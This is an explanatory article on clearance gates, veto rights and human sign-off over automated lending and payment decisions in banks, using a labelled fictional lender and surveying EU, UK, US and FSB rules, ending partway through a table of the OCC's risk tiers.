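# Human clearance gates and second-line veto rights over automated decisions in financial firms

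## Automated decisions, the three lines, and what a gate and a veto are

An automated decision in a financial firm is one that software produces and could carry out without a person, such as granting a loan or releasing a payment. A firm that wants people to be able to stop such decisions can set up a clearance gate, a point at which a decision cannot take effect until an authorised person approves it. It can also grant a veto right, the power to stop a decision that would otherwise go ahead. Either power can belong to the business that profits from the decision or to the firm's independent risk and compliance staff. Most of the hard questions arise when the independent staff hold it, because their job is to check the business without running it.

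Credit committees and risk officers rejected loans long before software began approving them. A committee reviews a handful of files at a meeting, while a scoring engine can process thousands a day and act on each within seconds. The firm therefore has to decide which decisions wait for a person, and what happens to them if that person never reviews them.

### Four decisions that software can carry out

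Lending is the clearest example of an automated decision. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to the draft, several banks have built models that approve or decline requests for new credit and for larger credit lines, particularly on cards and car loans. Such a model estimates how likely an applicant is to default. The surrounding software compares the estimate with a cut-off and opens or refuses the account.

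Payment decisions are similar but faster. A fraud model scores each payment while the customer waits, and the system releases the money or stops it. Sanctions screening software compares the names of customers and payees with government lists of people and companies that the firm may not deal with, and raises an alert when two names look alike. Either a member of staff or the software must then close the alert as a coincidence or escalate it. Closing an alert lets the customer or the payment through, even though it looks like clerical work. In trading, an algorithm picks the moment, price and size of an order and sends it to the market. The FSB sees little evidence so far of generative AI (models that produce text and other content) trading with full autonomy, though firms are exploring AI agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare the instructions for a trade.

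Many uses of AI in finance fall outside this group. For example, a regional bank in the FSB's case studies uses a generative tool to draft credit proposals for small businesses, which cut the preliminary work from more than a day to 15 minutes. The draft goes to a credit approver, so the process already has a gate.

AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, are moving this boundary. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active adoption of agents. More than half of those adopters were still running pilots. In guidance finished on 15 October 2026, the FSB told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. These triggers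 determine which decisions go to the gate.

### The three lines

Banks usually divide risk management among three groups, called the "three lines of defence" or the three lines. In *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, the first line is the business itself, which takes the risk and is responsible for managing it. The second line consists of the risk management and compliance functions, which oversee the business and assess its risks independently. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board assurance that the whole arrangement works.

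European rules follow the same pattern but allow some flexibility. The European Banking Authority's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) also places risk management and compliance in the second line. In its reply, GBIC (2025), the joint committee of the German banking industry, quotes a passage on technology risk from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. The passage requires independent control functions "in order to avoid conflicts of interest" and accepts either the three lines or another internal control model.

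A lending team whose pay depends on volume has a reason to judge a marginal applicant leniently, and so does the manager who would hear a complaint about it. Because of this conflict, the Basel Committee wants the risk function to stay out of revenue generation and its head, the chief risk officer, to report directly to the board or the board's risk committee. The board or that committee must also approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer. Risk managers who have moved from a business line should not oversee the activities they used to run. Similar concerns apply to internal audit, the third line. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which restated the three lines model in its *Statements of Position* in July 2026, asks for safeguards whenever the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties.

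Keeping risk staff separate from the business may leave them knowing less about lending, because they never make loans. According to the Basel Committee, some banks rotate staff between the business and the risk function for this reason. The committee sees benefits in the practice as long as nobody reviews their own former work.

For AI, the FSB suggests that the business assess each use and its controls, while the second line monitors AI risk across the whole firm and makes its own assessments of matters such as data quality and model performance. Software also blurs the boundaries between the lines somewhat. *Unpicking the three lines*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, notes that second-line compliance checks now often run automatically alongside the first line, in real time. A compliance rule inside a lending engine can still be independent, provided that the lending team cannot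 change it.

### Northmere, an invented lender

Northmere Bank is a fictional example, and all its figures are invented. Its credit engine decides 10,000 credit-line applications a day. The retail lending division owns the engine and earns the income from the loans, so it is the first line. Credit officers in the risk function report to the chief risk officer and are part of the second line. Some of the engine's decisions take effect only after these officers clear them.

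Northmere's five officers cannot clear all 10,000 decisions a day. If one review takes 12 minutes, 10,000 reviews take 2,000 hours, which is a day's work for 250 officers. Five officers can review 200 decisions a day, or 2% of the total. The other 9,800 take effect without an officer's review, and the bank relies on other controls for them.

### Four powers that firms confuse

Northmere's risk function has four distinct powers over the engine, and a bank could grant any of them without the rest.

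It can approve or refuse a model before the bank uses it. In one of the FSB's case studies, a bank tested a machine-learning model, found substantive adverse outcomes, postponed further deployment and kept its existing model. Some banks "certify" an AI agent for use within defined boundaries. Approval of this kind is a judgment about the model in general. If Northmere's engine were right 97% of the time, it might well deserve approval but would still produce 300 wrong decisions a day.

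The risk function can also set limits within which the engine acts, such as a $100,000 ceiling on any line it grants. The board may rule out whole uses, and the FSB gives the example of "fully automated decision-making in critical business areas". Limits cover every decision and require no review of individual cases, but they address only the risks somebody foresaw. Setting limits is far from case-by-case control, as a large bank in the FSB's case studies shows. An AI agent there proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's fraud analysts review and approve each rule before it goes live. Software then applies the rules to the millions of payments the bank processes each day.

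Gates and vetoes confer a different power, that of clearing or blocking a single decision. For agents that move money, the FSB suggests human approval or dual authorisation (two people must agree) above a set value. Of the four powers, this is the only one that has a person look at the facts of a single case. It is also slow. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, accept that human review can cause delays and argue for matching the amount of review to the risk.

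Finally, the risk function can halt the engine with a kill switch. The FSB uses this term for both a complete shutdown, as with algorithmic trading, and a gradual change-over from automatic to human operation. A halt at Northmere would stop thousands of sound decisions along with the bad ones, so nobody would use it over one doubtful loan. It also would not recover money from credit lines already open.

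The usual terms for human oversight obscure these differences. The FSB uses "human-in-command" to mean high-level oversight, such as deciding how much autonomy a system has. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate the same term with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's individual predictions. A bank that claims to have a human in command might therefore mean either a person who can stop a loan or a committee that discusses settings. The FSB defines "human-in-the-loop" as human approval of all decisions, so a gate that requires approval for only 2% of them does not qualify, even though the control over those 2% is just as strict. Asking what a named person can stop, and until when, is more informative.

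### What silence means

A clearance gate blocks a decision until an officer approves it, so the decision does not take effect if the officer is ill, busy or undecided. Under a veto right, which a firm's policies and sometimes its supervisor's rules confer, the decision goes ahead unless somebody objects, even if nobody has reviewed it.

Suppose a catering company applies to Northmere at 10:00 for a credit line of $80,000. The engine approves the application within seconds and opens the line. It also places the file in a credit officer's queue, because the turnover on the form does not match the bank statements. The officer has the right to veto the decision, but the bank has not placed a hold on it, which would prevent anyone from carrying it out. At 10:40 the customer draws $65,000. At 11:30 the officer opens the file, sees that the statements belong to a different company, and vetoes the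 credit line.

The officer had the authority and made the right call within 90 minutes. Northmere can cancel the unused $15,000. The rest has become a debt to collect from somebody who may have lied to get it. With a hold, the same objection at the same time would have prevented the loss:

| Arrangement | The officer objects at 11:30 | Nobody opens the file |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, no hold | $65,000 has gone; Northmere cancels $15,000 | The line stays open |
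| Veto, with a hold until 14:00 | The line never opens | The line opens at 14:00 |
| Clearance gate | The line never opens | The line stays shut until someone signs |

A timed hold gives the officer a few hours to review a file, but the file still passes if nobody reads it. On a day with a long queue, the unread files might include the worst ones. A hold that has no time limit and that only a signature can end is a clearance gate, whatever the bank's policy documents call it.

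The gate can fail too, by delaying honest customers. When one of the five officers is away, 40 applicants a day wait longer for credit that most of them deserve. Northmere would reasonably accept this delay for large first-time credit lines, where the customer can draw the money and disappear. The delay makes much less sense for a $200 increase on a card that the customer has paid on time for years.

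### Overrides, overruling and the second-line signature

Overrides and overruling are easy to confuse with vetoes. An override happens when a person replaces the system's decision with another, as when the officer reads the application for $80,000 and grants $30,000. Overruling happens when the officer blocks the loan, the head of lending objects, and a more senior person or committee sets the veto aside. Northmere should count these separately, because frequent overrides suggest that officers disagree with the engine's credit decisions, while frequent overruling suggests that officers' objections have little effect. In that case the bank may lack effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and influence to bring about change.

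Overrides can also weaken the separation between the lines. An officer who settles on $30,000 has made a lending decision, which is the business's job. The Basel Committee discusses a similar problem in a note on chief risk officers who sit on credit committees. Taking part gives them early knowledge of the bank's exposures, but it can leave them in a conflicted position if they later need to criticise a loan they helped to approve. The Committee adds that some banks have found it better to give the chief risk officer a veto but no power of approval. It offers no data for this and does not ask every bank to do the same.

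The same reasoning still applies to Northmere's gate. Its five officers together clear 200 files a day and so sign about 50,000 decisions a year, and an officer who cleared a loan in March has a reason to defend it in September. A bare veto largely avoids this conflict, because an officer who never opened the file has endorsed nothing, but it also lets the catering company draw its $65,000. Northmere could keep the gate and reduce the conflict by leaving the lending decision with the business, recording the officer's signature only as "no objection", and having a different officer review the loans later. That should help with the later review, but it is less clear that anyone will remember the difference between "no objection" and "approved" once a loan has gone bad.

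## The second line's right to veto: source, scope and appeal

A bank decides whether its risk staff can veto a decision. The EBA's 2025 draft guidelines on internal governance introduce the veto with the words "If an institution wishes to grant". Northmere's credit officers can therefore block a loan only because the bank has adopted a policy that lets them. Separate rules on human review of individual decisions mainly concern the customer.

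### What the European guidelines ask for

A bank that gives its head of risk a veto should specify the scope of the right, the procedure for escalation or appeal, and how its management body (the executives who direct the bank and the board members who oversee them) will be involved. The EBA gives credit decisions, investment decisions and the setting of a limit as examples of what the head of risk might veto. In each case the decision must be made below the level of the management body, so the head of risk cannot veto the board's decisions.

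The head of risk should still be able to challenge the board's decisions, and the bank should formally document the grounds. The EBA also wants banks that grant no veto to set up "strengthened processes" for approving any decision on which the head of risk has expressed a negative view, but it does not define "strengthened". Northmere might require the chief executive's signature on any loan that the chief risk officer opposed, which would make the objection harder to ignore without making it binding.

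The final guidelines appeared in 2026, and A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026) lists their key changes from the 2021 version. The veto is not on the list, so the provision probably remains. The guidelines apply from two months after publication in all EU languages. They are not legally binding, but firms are expected to make every effort to comply.

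The veto provision leaves two gaps for a bank that automates its decisions. It covers only the head of risk, who could not personally read the 50,000 files a year that go through Northmere's gate, so the five credit officers need a written delegation. Without one, a lender in a dispute could reasonably ask where their authority comes from. The EBA has no matching provision for the head of compliance, so Northmere has to write a separate power if it wants compliance staff to be able to block the closing of a sanctions alert.

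Changes to the engine itself go through a different process. The EBA wants the risk and compliance functions to take part in approving new products and significant changes to existing products, processes and systems. The risk function should also be able to require the full approval process for a change to an existing product. If the lending division wanted to lower the engine's cut-off score and called this routine maintenance, the chief risk officer could insist on a full review, and the cut-off would stay where it was in the meantime. The guidelines leave the definition of a "significant change" to the bank's own policy, so which changes need approval depends heavily on that definition.

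### The American standards and their shrinking reach

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the "heightened standards" of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC (2025) traces them to a programme it began in 2010 and formalised as guidelines in 2014. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026) describes the core requirement as a written risk governance framework that covers all three lines and starts from a statement of risk appetite (how much risk the bank is willing to take). Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* also lists risk limits, a three-year strategic plan and programmes for pay and performance. None of these elements is a veto, although a bank could write one into its framework.

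In December 2025 the OCC proposed applying the standards to far fewer banks by raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion in average total consolidated assets. According to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026), the number of covered banks would fall from 38 to eight. Mondaq reports a fall from 31 organisations to five. Its counts are presumably lower because one organisation can own several banks. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank if its operations are highly complex or present a heightened risk.

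The proposal could also affect who may hold a veto. The OCC asked for comments by 2 March 2026 on whether to remove or adjust the roles of the three lines, and whether to let banks divide those roles more freely. A bank might then move its credit officers into the lending division, where they could still refuse a loan but would work for the person who wanted to make it.

Banks that drop out of the standards are still supervised, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the OCC still expects robust risk governance from them. But examiners may find it harder to insist on it. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a final rule on when examiners may make a formal criticism, known as a "matter requiring attention". According to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*, examiners generally need either an actual violation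 of a banking law or regulation, or an imprudent practice that could materially harm the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund. If Northmere were an American bank whose head of lending could set vetoes aside at will, an examiner would probably have to link that power to likely losses before formally criticising it.

The OCC has also rescinded its recovery planning guidelines for banks with at least $100 billion in assets (*OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Those guidelines covered how a bank plans for severe stress, and the heightened standards remain in place without them.

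### Protecting the person who refuses

A veto does little good if the risk officer could lose their job for using it. Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive guards against this for the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit. As the EBA restates it, they must be independent senior managers with distinct responsibility for their functions. The bank must not remove them without prior approval from the management body "in its supervisory function", meaning the people who oversee the executives. The Basel Committee's rule on dismissing a chief risk officer has the same purpose.

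The EBA adds that a significant bank should promptly tell its supervisor about the approval and the main reasons for the removal. A chief executive who wants to remove a stubborn chief risk officer therefore first has to persuade the board members who oversee management, and can then expect the supervisor to read the reasons.

The way control staff are paid can weaken their veto even if nobody threatens to dismiss them. Under the draft guidelines, their pay should not depend on the performance of the activities they monitor, and the supervisory side of the board should directly oversee the pay of the heads of control functions. A bonus for loan volume would plainly break the first rule. A target for files reviewed per hour is less obviously a problem, but it could also discourage vetoes, because an officer can record "no objection" faster than the reasons for a veto.

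Reporting lines matter for the same reason. The EBA does not want the head of a control function to report to anyone who manages the activities that the function monitors. Smaller banks may combine the risk and compliance functions under one senior person, who may be an executive member of the management body, provided the bank assesses and deals with the conflicts of interest. An appeal at such a bank might be a dispute between two executives, decided by a third who meets with both of them every week.

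These protections against removal cover the heads of functions. Northmere's five credit officers have no equivalent under Article 76 and depend on the chief risk officer to defend them. Any further protection has to come from the bank's own policy.

Officers also need the practical means to refuse. The officer who vetoed the catering company's credit line could do so because the file contained the bank statements, and the EBA wants control functions to have access to all the information they need about every business line. Duffus and May (2026) point out in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that a named person inside the bank has no real authority to stop an outside supplier's system unless the contract grants it. They are writing about shutting down whole systems, but the same applies to a single loan if the supplier's software opens the account and the bank cannot place a hold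 on it.

### Four ways to design the power

A bank can answer the EBA's questions about scope, appeal and the board's role by making the veto final, letting it suspend a decision until someone more senior rules on it, requiring joint approval, or setting limits in advance.

| Design | Who can overrule the second line | By when | What the bank writes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final veto | Nobody below the board | No deadline; the refusal stands | The ground for refusal and the evidence |
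| Veto that suspends until escalation | A named senior person or body | A fixed number of working days, with a stated default | The objection, the appeal and the reasons for the outcome |
| Joint approval | Nobody; both sides must agree, or their superiors must | Before the decision takes effect | Both signatures and what each one means |
| Limits set in advance | Whoever sets the limit | Before the decision exceeds the limit | The limit, its rationale and any exceptions |

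A final veto suits cases in which no commercial argument should change the answer. If a payee is on a sanctions list, the size of the customer's account is irrelevant. The business should still be able to show that the officer has made a factual error, such as confusing two people with the same name. Final vetoes suit credit decisions less well, since most of these involve a judgment about probability and a cautious officer can be wrong for years without anybody finding out. Because the EBA expects an escalation or appeal procedure, "final" can sensibly mean only that nobody below the board can reverse the refusal.

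With a suspending veto, the decision stays on hold while the business appeals. This gives the bank a way to correct an overly cautious officer and fits the idea of a strengthened process for contested decisions. The most important detail is what happens if nobody rules on the appeal. Suppose Northmere sends appeals to a committee that meets every ten working days, and a veto expires after five. A veto cast in the first half of the cycle would expire before the committee met, so the head of lending could win about half of all disputes by waiting.

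Duffus and May argue that committees with shared authority tend to stall when speed matters most. They work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, and they don't measure the delay. Their point still seems plausible, because one named person with a deadline can decide a credit appeal in a day. However, a determined head of lending can also pressure one person more easily than a committee.

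Joint approval requires signatures from both the lender and the credit officer. If they disagree, the loan does not go ahead, or the decision goes to the head of lending and the chief risk officer, who may also disagree. The process has no built-in tie-breaker, so the bank should say in advance when an unresolved application lapses. It should also record what each signature means. The lender's could mean that the loan is worth making, and the credit officer's that it is within policy. Otherwise, each signer can claim to have relied on the other.

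When limits are set in advance, the risk function proposes a ceiling, the board or a senior committee adopts it, and the software enforces it. A lender who wants to exceed the ceiling has to ask for an exception or a new limit. The EBA wants banks to have a defined process for escalating any breach. The risk function should then find the cause and compare the cost of keeping the exposure with the cost of closing it, reducing it or hedging it with an offsetting position. The risk function should report material breaches directly to the supervisory side of the board.

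A veto over a limit can be far more powerful than a veto over a loan. Suppose Northmere's lending division wants to raise the engine's ceiling from $100,000 to $150,000, and 40 applicants a day ask for amounts in that range. By vetoing the change, the chief risk officer would decide about 10,000 cases a year without reviewing any of them. The officer loses this power if the board sets the ceiling, because the veto does not apply to board decisions. The officer can then only argue against the change and have the grounds recorded.

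Most banks would need a mixture of controls. Northmere could use limits for ordinary credit lines, a suspending veto for the 200 files its officers review each day, and a final veto for confirmed sanctions matches. Joint approval is harder to justify there, because it takes as much of the officers' time as the gate does and makes them party to the lending decision.

### Does a risk function that clears loans end up owning them?

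The main objection to a second-line gate is that it gives the risk function a stake in the portfolio it is supposed to criticise, because officers who sign 50,000 decisions a year have a reason to defend them later.

The draft guidelines give this objection some support. The EBA considers a control function independent only if its staff perform no operational tasks within the activities they monitor, and clearing credit applications looks very much like an operational task in a lending business. Yet the EBA also wants the risk function to be actively involved in all material risk management decisions, while the business and ultimately the management body remain accountable for them. It evidently believes that staff can take part in a decision without being accountable for it.

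The usual defence is that the power to refuse loans differs from the power to originate them. An officer with only a veto cannot find a customer, choose the price, increase the amount or add a loan that the business does not want. The bank makes only loans that the lending division proposed and the officers did not veto. If the bank follows the rules on pay, the officers also earn nothing from the loans they let through.

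This defence works well for an officer who blocks three loans a month and doesn't open most of the other files. The EBA appears to take a similar view, since the same draft contains both the ban on operational tasks and the option of a veto.

The distinction between vetoing and approving is less clear when every case needs clearance. The firm then cannot make any loan without the officer's consent, so declining to refuse a loan is almost the same as approving it. The 250 officers Northmere would need to clear every application would in effect be a second lending department, reporting to the chief risk officer.

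A gate that stops few applications can still cover much of the money requested. Northmere's officers see only 2% of applications, but these include many of the largest. Suppose the reviewed applications average $60,000 and the rest average $2,000. The 200 reviewed files would total $12 million a day and the other 9,800 would total $19.6 million, so the second line would rule on 38% of the money requested. A bank that measures its officers' involvement by file count could badly underestimate how much of the portfolio they have signed.

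A veto also starts to resemble origination when the officer attaches conditions, such as a smaller loan, or when the officer's refusals follow a pattern. An officer who vetoes every loan to a restaurant and clears every loan to a dentist has in effect set a lending policy without committee approval.

Officers who can only refuse loans are biased towards refusing, because they have to answer for bad loans they let through but not for good loans they turned down. Take a $50,000 credit line that should earn the bank $2,500, with a 2% chance of default and a loss of 60% of the balance in a default. The expected loss is $600, so the bank should want the loan. But the officer gets no credit for the $2,500 and may face awkward questions about a $30,000 loss. Refusing is safer for the officer, but the bank loses the expected profit and the customer loses the loan. This is a good reason to allow appeals,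 even for someone mainly worried about reckless lending.

Lending staff may also check large files less carefully if they know that an officer will check every one, which would leave the bank with two reviews that are each weaker than one good one. To limit this, Northmere could have underwriters in the lending division do a routine check, and have the credit officers review only the files that the underwriters want to approve. The underwriters would then be responsible for the lending decision in practice as well as formally.

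The independence objection is therefore a strong reason to keep second-line clearance narrow and to have other people review the portfolio afterwards. It is a weaker reason to deny the second line a veto altogether, because a risk function that can only advise keeps its independence but cannot stop the loans it objects to.

### A model clause for Northmere

The following clause combines Northmere's clearance gate with a suspending veto.

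> The chief risk officer may veto a credit-line decision and may delegate this power in writing to named credit officers. The power covers any decision by the credit engine or lending staff to open or increase a credit line, if the bank's triggers have sent it for review. It does not cover board decisions. The credit line stays on hold until a credit officer records "no objection", and a veto keeps the hold in place. The officer records the reasons for a veto by the end of the working day but does not propose another amount, price or condition. Lending staff may submit a new proposal. The head of retail lending may appeal to the chief executive within two working days. The chief executive hears the chief risk officer and decides in writing within two further working days. Reversing a veto on a line above $75,000 also requires the signature of the chair of the board's risk committee. If nobody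 decides in time, the veto stands. Each quarter, the chief risk officer reports the number of vetoes, appeals and reversals to the board's risk committee, with the reasons for each reversal. Nobody in retail lending sets or influences a credit officer's pay, appraisal or posting. Before the bank dismisses a credit officer, the chief risk officer must agree and give the reasons to the board's risk committee.

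Part 1 fills the gap in the European provision, which mentions only the head of risk. It also lets the bank tell on any given day who holds the veto. Part 2 follows the draft guidelines in limiting the veto to decisions made below board level. It includes decisions by lending staff, because they could otherwise avoid the veto by taking an application out of the engine and approving it by hand.

Part 3 is the clearance gate. Without its first sentence, the officers would have only a veto, and the catering company could draw its $65,000 again.

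Part 4 lets officers refuse proposals but not originate them. An officer who thinks $30,000 would be safe can explain what is wrong with $80,000 and leave the lender to draw the conclusion. This is a little artificial, and some officers will hint, but the lender still has to make the new proposal and sign it.

If the officer vetoes the $80,000 application at 11:30 on Monday, the head of retail lending has until the end of Wednesday to appeal under part 5. The chief executive then has until the end of Friday at the latest to decide, but cannot reverse the veto alone because the credit line exceeds $75,000. If the chief executive is travelling and does nothing, the veto stands, so the lending division has a reason to press for a decision.

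This appeal route only works if appeals are rare. If the officers veto 20 of their 200 daily files and the lending division appeals against one veto in 50, the chief executive hears roughly 100 appeals a year, or two a week. If the division appealed against half of the vetoes, the chief executive would face ten appeals a day, and Northmere would have to name a deputy for the smaller cases, preferably someone whose pay does not depend on lending, such as the chief legal officer.

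In smaller cases, the chief executive can reverse a veto alone, though the report in part 6 gives the board a role. A single reversal may be sensible, but if the chief executive reverses 90 of 100 vetoes on appeal, the committee should find out whether the officers are too cautious or the chief executive is too eager for income.

Part 7 gives the credit officers a weaker version of the protection that Article 76 gives their chief, but it cannot stop the bank from cutting the whole team's budget. If the team shrank from five officers to three, it could review only 120 files a day, and under part 3 the other 80 applicants would wait. The lending division would soon complain about the delay, probably to the chief executive, who also hears its appeals.

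## What laws and supervisors require of human sign-off

No general rule in the EU, the UK or the United States requires a bank to have a person sign each loan before it takes effect. The binding laws mainly protect individual customers against decisions made by software alone, and they often let the bank wait for a complaint before bringing in a person. Financial supervisors have written more about what makes a reviewer effective, but most of what they have written is guidance.

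### When a person must be involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A bank may still decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. It could therefore refuse 1,000 card applications overnight without human review, as long as a person would reconsider any refusals that applicants contested. European data protection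 authorities read "necessary" narrowly and expect firms to consider less intrusive methods first, but their guidance accepts that a very large number of applications can make human review impractical. Northmere, with 10,000 applications a day, could reasonably argue that it needs to decide by software alone.

The bank can also avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, which makes a clearance gate attractive for legal reasons as well as for risk control. But the EU's Court of Justice indicated in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that a signature may not be enough. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the weight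 of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the customer's legal protection, because the agency would not be treated as making a decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not produced.

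The judgment concerns an outside agency's score, but its reasoning also poses a problem for any bank whose staff sign whatever the software recommends. The court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". If Northmere's officers depart from the engine's recommendation in 20 of their 200 daily files, the 10% rate alone does not show whether they rely on it strongly, because the engine may be right about the other 180. Evidence that the officers considered information the engine had not used, such as the bank statements, would help Northmere more.

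Even a carefully run gate would do little for most of the people Article 22 protects. Northmere's officers review decisions to open or increase a credit line, but the customers most likely to invoke Article 22 are those the engine turned down. Northmere therefore needs a separate way for refused applicants to reach a person. Article 22 also covers only individuals, so the catering company that drew $65,000 has no rights under it, although a caterer trading in her own name would.

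The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers rights when a lender's assessment of them involves automated processing of personal data. They can obtain a clear explanation, express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if a person took part in the original decision.

The UK has moved the other way. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that have been in force since February 2026. Firms may now make significant decisions by software alone without relying on a contract or consent, though much stricter conditions apply if they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell customers about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A bank may therefore decide an ordinary card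 application by software before any person is involved.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more than individual decisions. It classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and Article 26 sets out the duties of firms that use them. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027.

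Neither article requires a person to approve each credit decision. The omission appears deliberate, because Article 14 does contain a strict clearance gate for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice that states the specific reasons or explains how to obtain them. Software can prepare and send the notice.

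The FSB has moved closer to recommending a gate for AI agents. In its June 2026 draft, it suggested that firms define which actions need human approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original scope. The draft also mentioned triggers for switching between forms of oversight when performance changed or a user asked. For example, an agent might move from human approval of every decision to "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which people intervene periodically or when necessary. In the final October version, the triggers instead determine when the agent must seek approval. Northmere could apply such a trigger directly, for instance by making an agent stop for approval before lending more than $50,000 to a new customer.

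The draft also suggested adapting personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", an idea the FSB dropped from the final version. The comparison has some practical value, since an agent needs an identity, permissions and a supervisor. But an agent cannot lose its salary or career over a bad loan, and the label could obscure who is responsible for one. The draft left ultimate accountability with firms and individuals, even where machines do most of the monitoring.

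### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 22 of the GDPR mentions "human intervention" without defining it. The data protection authorities' guidance fills part of the gap, and later texts are more specific:

| Text | What the reviewer needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on GDPR Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision; consideration of all the relevant data | Guidance on a binding law |
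| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "Meaningful" involvement in taking the decision | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support; the ability to interpret, disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system | Binding from December 2027 |
| FSB draft | Ability, authority and incentive to intervene | Voluntary |
| OCC examiner framework | Information, authority and practical ability to intervene | Aid for examiners |

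The British test is the least specific. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. In judging this, the firm must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Until they do, a bank has to argue from the facts of its own process, which is difficult when a credit decision rests almost entirely on a score.

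The AI Act requires the supplier to build a system that people can understand and interrupt, and the bank to assign people who are capable of doing so. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a supplier sold Northmere an engine that displayed only "approve" and a score, the bank's officers would have no way to interpret the result, even with training.

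Only the FSB version includes incentive. A reviewer with authority and information would still be affected by an hourly file target. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also suggests that firms assess whether their overseers are effective and, when buying a system, check how far its design allows for meaningful oversight.

The American test, from the OCC's examiner framework, places more weight on practical ability. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) summarises the test as whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene when necessary. The officer who vetoed the catering company's credit line had enough information and authority but, without a hold, lacked the practical ability to intervene.

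Too much work can also leave reviewers unable to intervene. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that high volumes of approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to act, may undermine oversight. If Northmere sent its five officers 300 files a day instead of 200, they would have eight minutes per file instead of 12. They would have the same legal authority, but they might stop comparing the bank statements with the application form.

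Lawyers disagree about how strong the American test is. According to the National Law Review, a designated reviewer "must have" the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt the system's actions, while Greenberg Traurig writes that a reviewer "may need" them. The weaker wording fits the framework better, because the OCC describes what controls "could" or "may" involve and does not intend to create new duties.

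### How much force the American framework has

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced the framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in ordinary business. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI and its advancing capabilities, so the framework also covers fairly simple systems. For example, the OCC says a rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

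The framework creates no new requirement. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, and Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that departing from it does not by itself break the law or justify a formal "matter requiring attention". The stricter standard for such criticisms took effect on 2 November, two days before the framework appeared. An examiner who found Northmere's officers approving files without reading them could raise the problem informally, but a formal criticism would have to meet that standard.

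Existing law still applies to the decisions. If software closes money-laundering alerts and staff approve the closures without reading the alerts, the bank may breach the Bank Secrecy Act, whatever the framework's status. A careless review of credit refusals could leave a fair-lending violation undetected. Examiners can draw questions from the framework in both cases, but any penalty would come from the existing law.

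The OCC illustrates its approach with four tiers of risk. Steptoe lists seven factors behind them: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well people can explain the output, and where the system came from. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) adds that explainability includes whether the bank can trace a result to reasons good enough for an adverse action notice. The tiers, as Crowell & Moring reproduce them, are roughly as follows:

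| Tier | Typical system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some autonomy; high impact; hard to reverse | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, handling of money-laundering alerts, messages that agents send to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Document summaries for credit memos |
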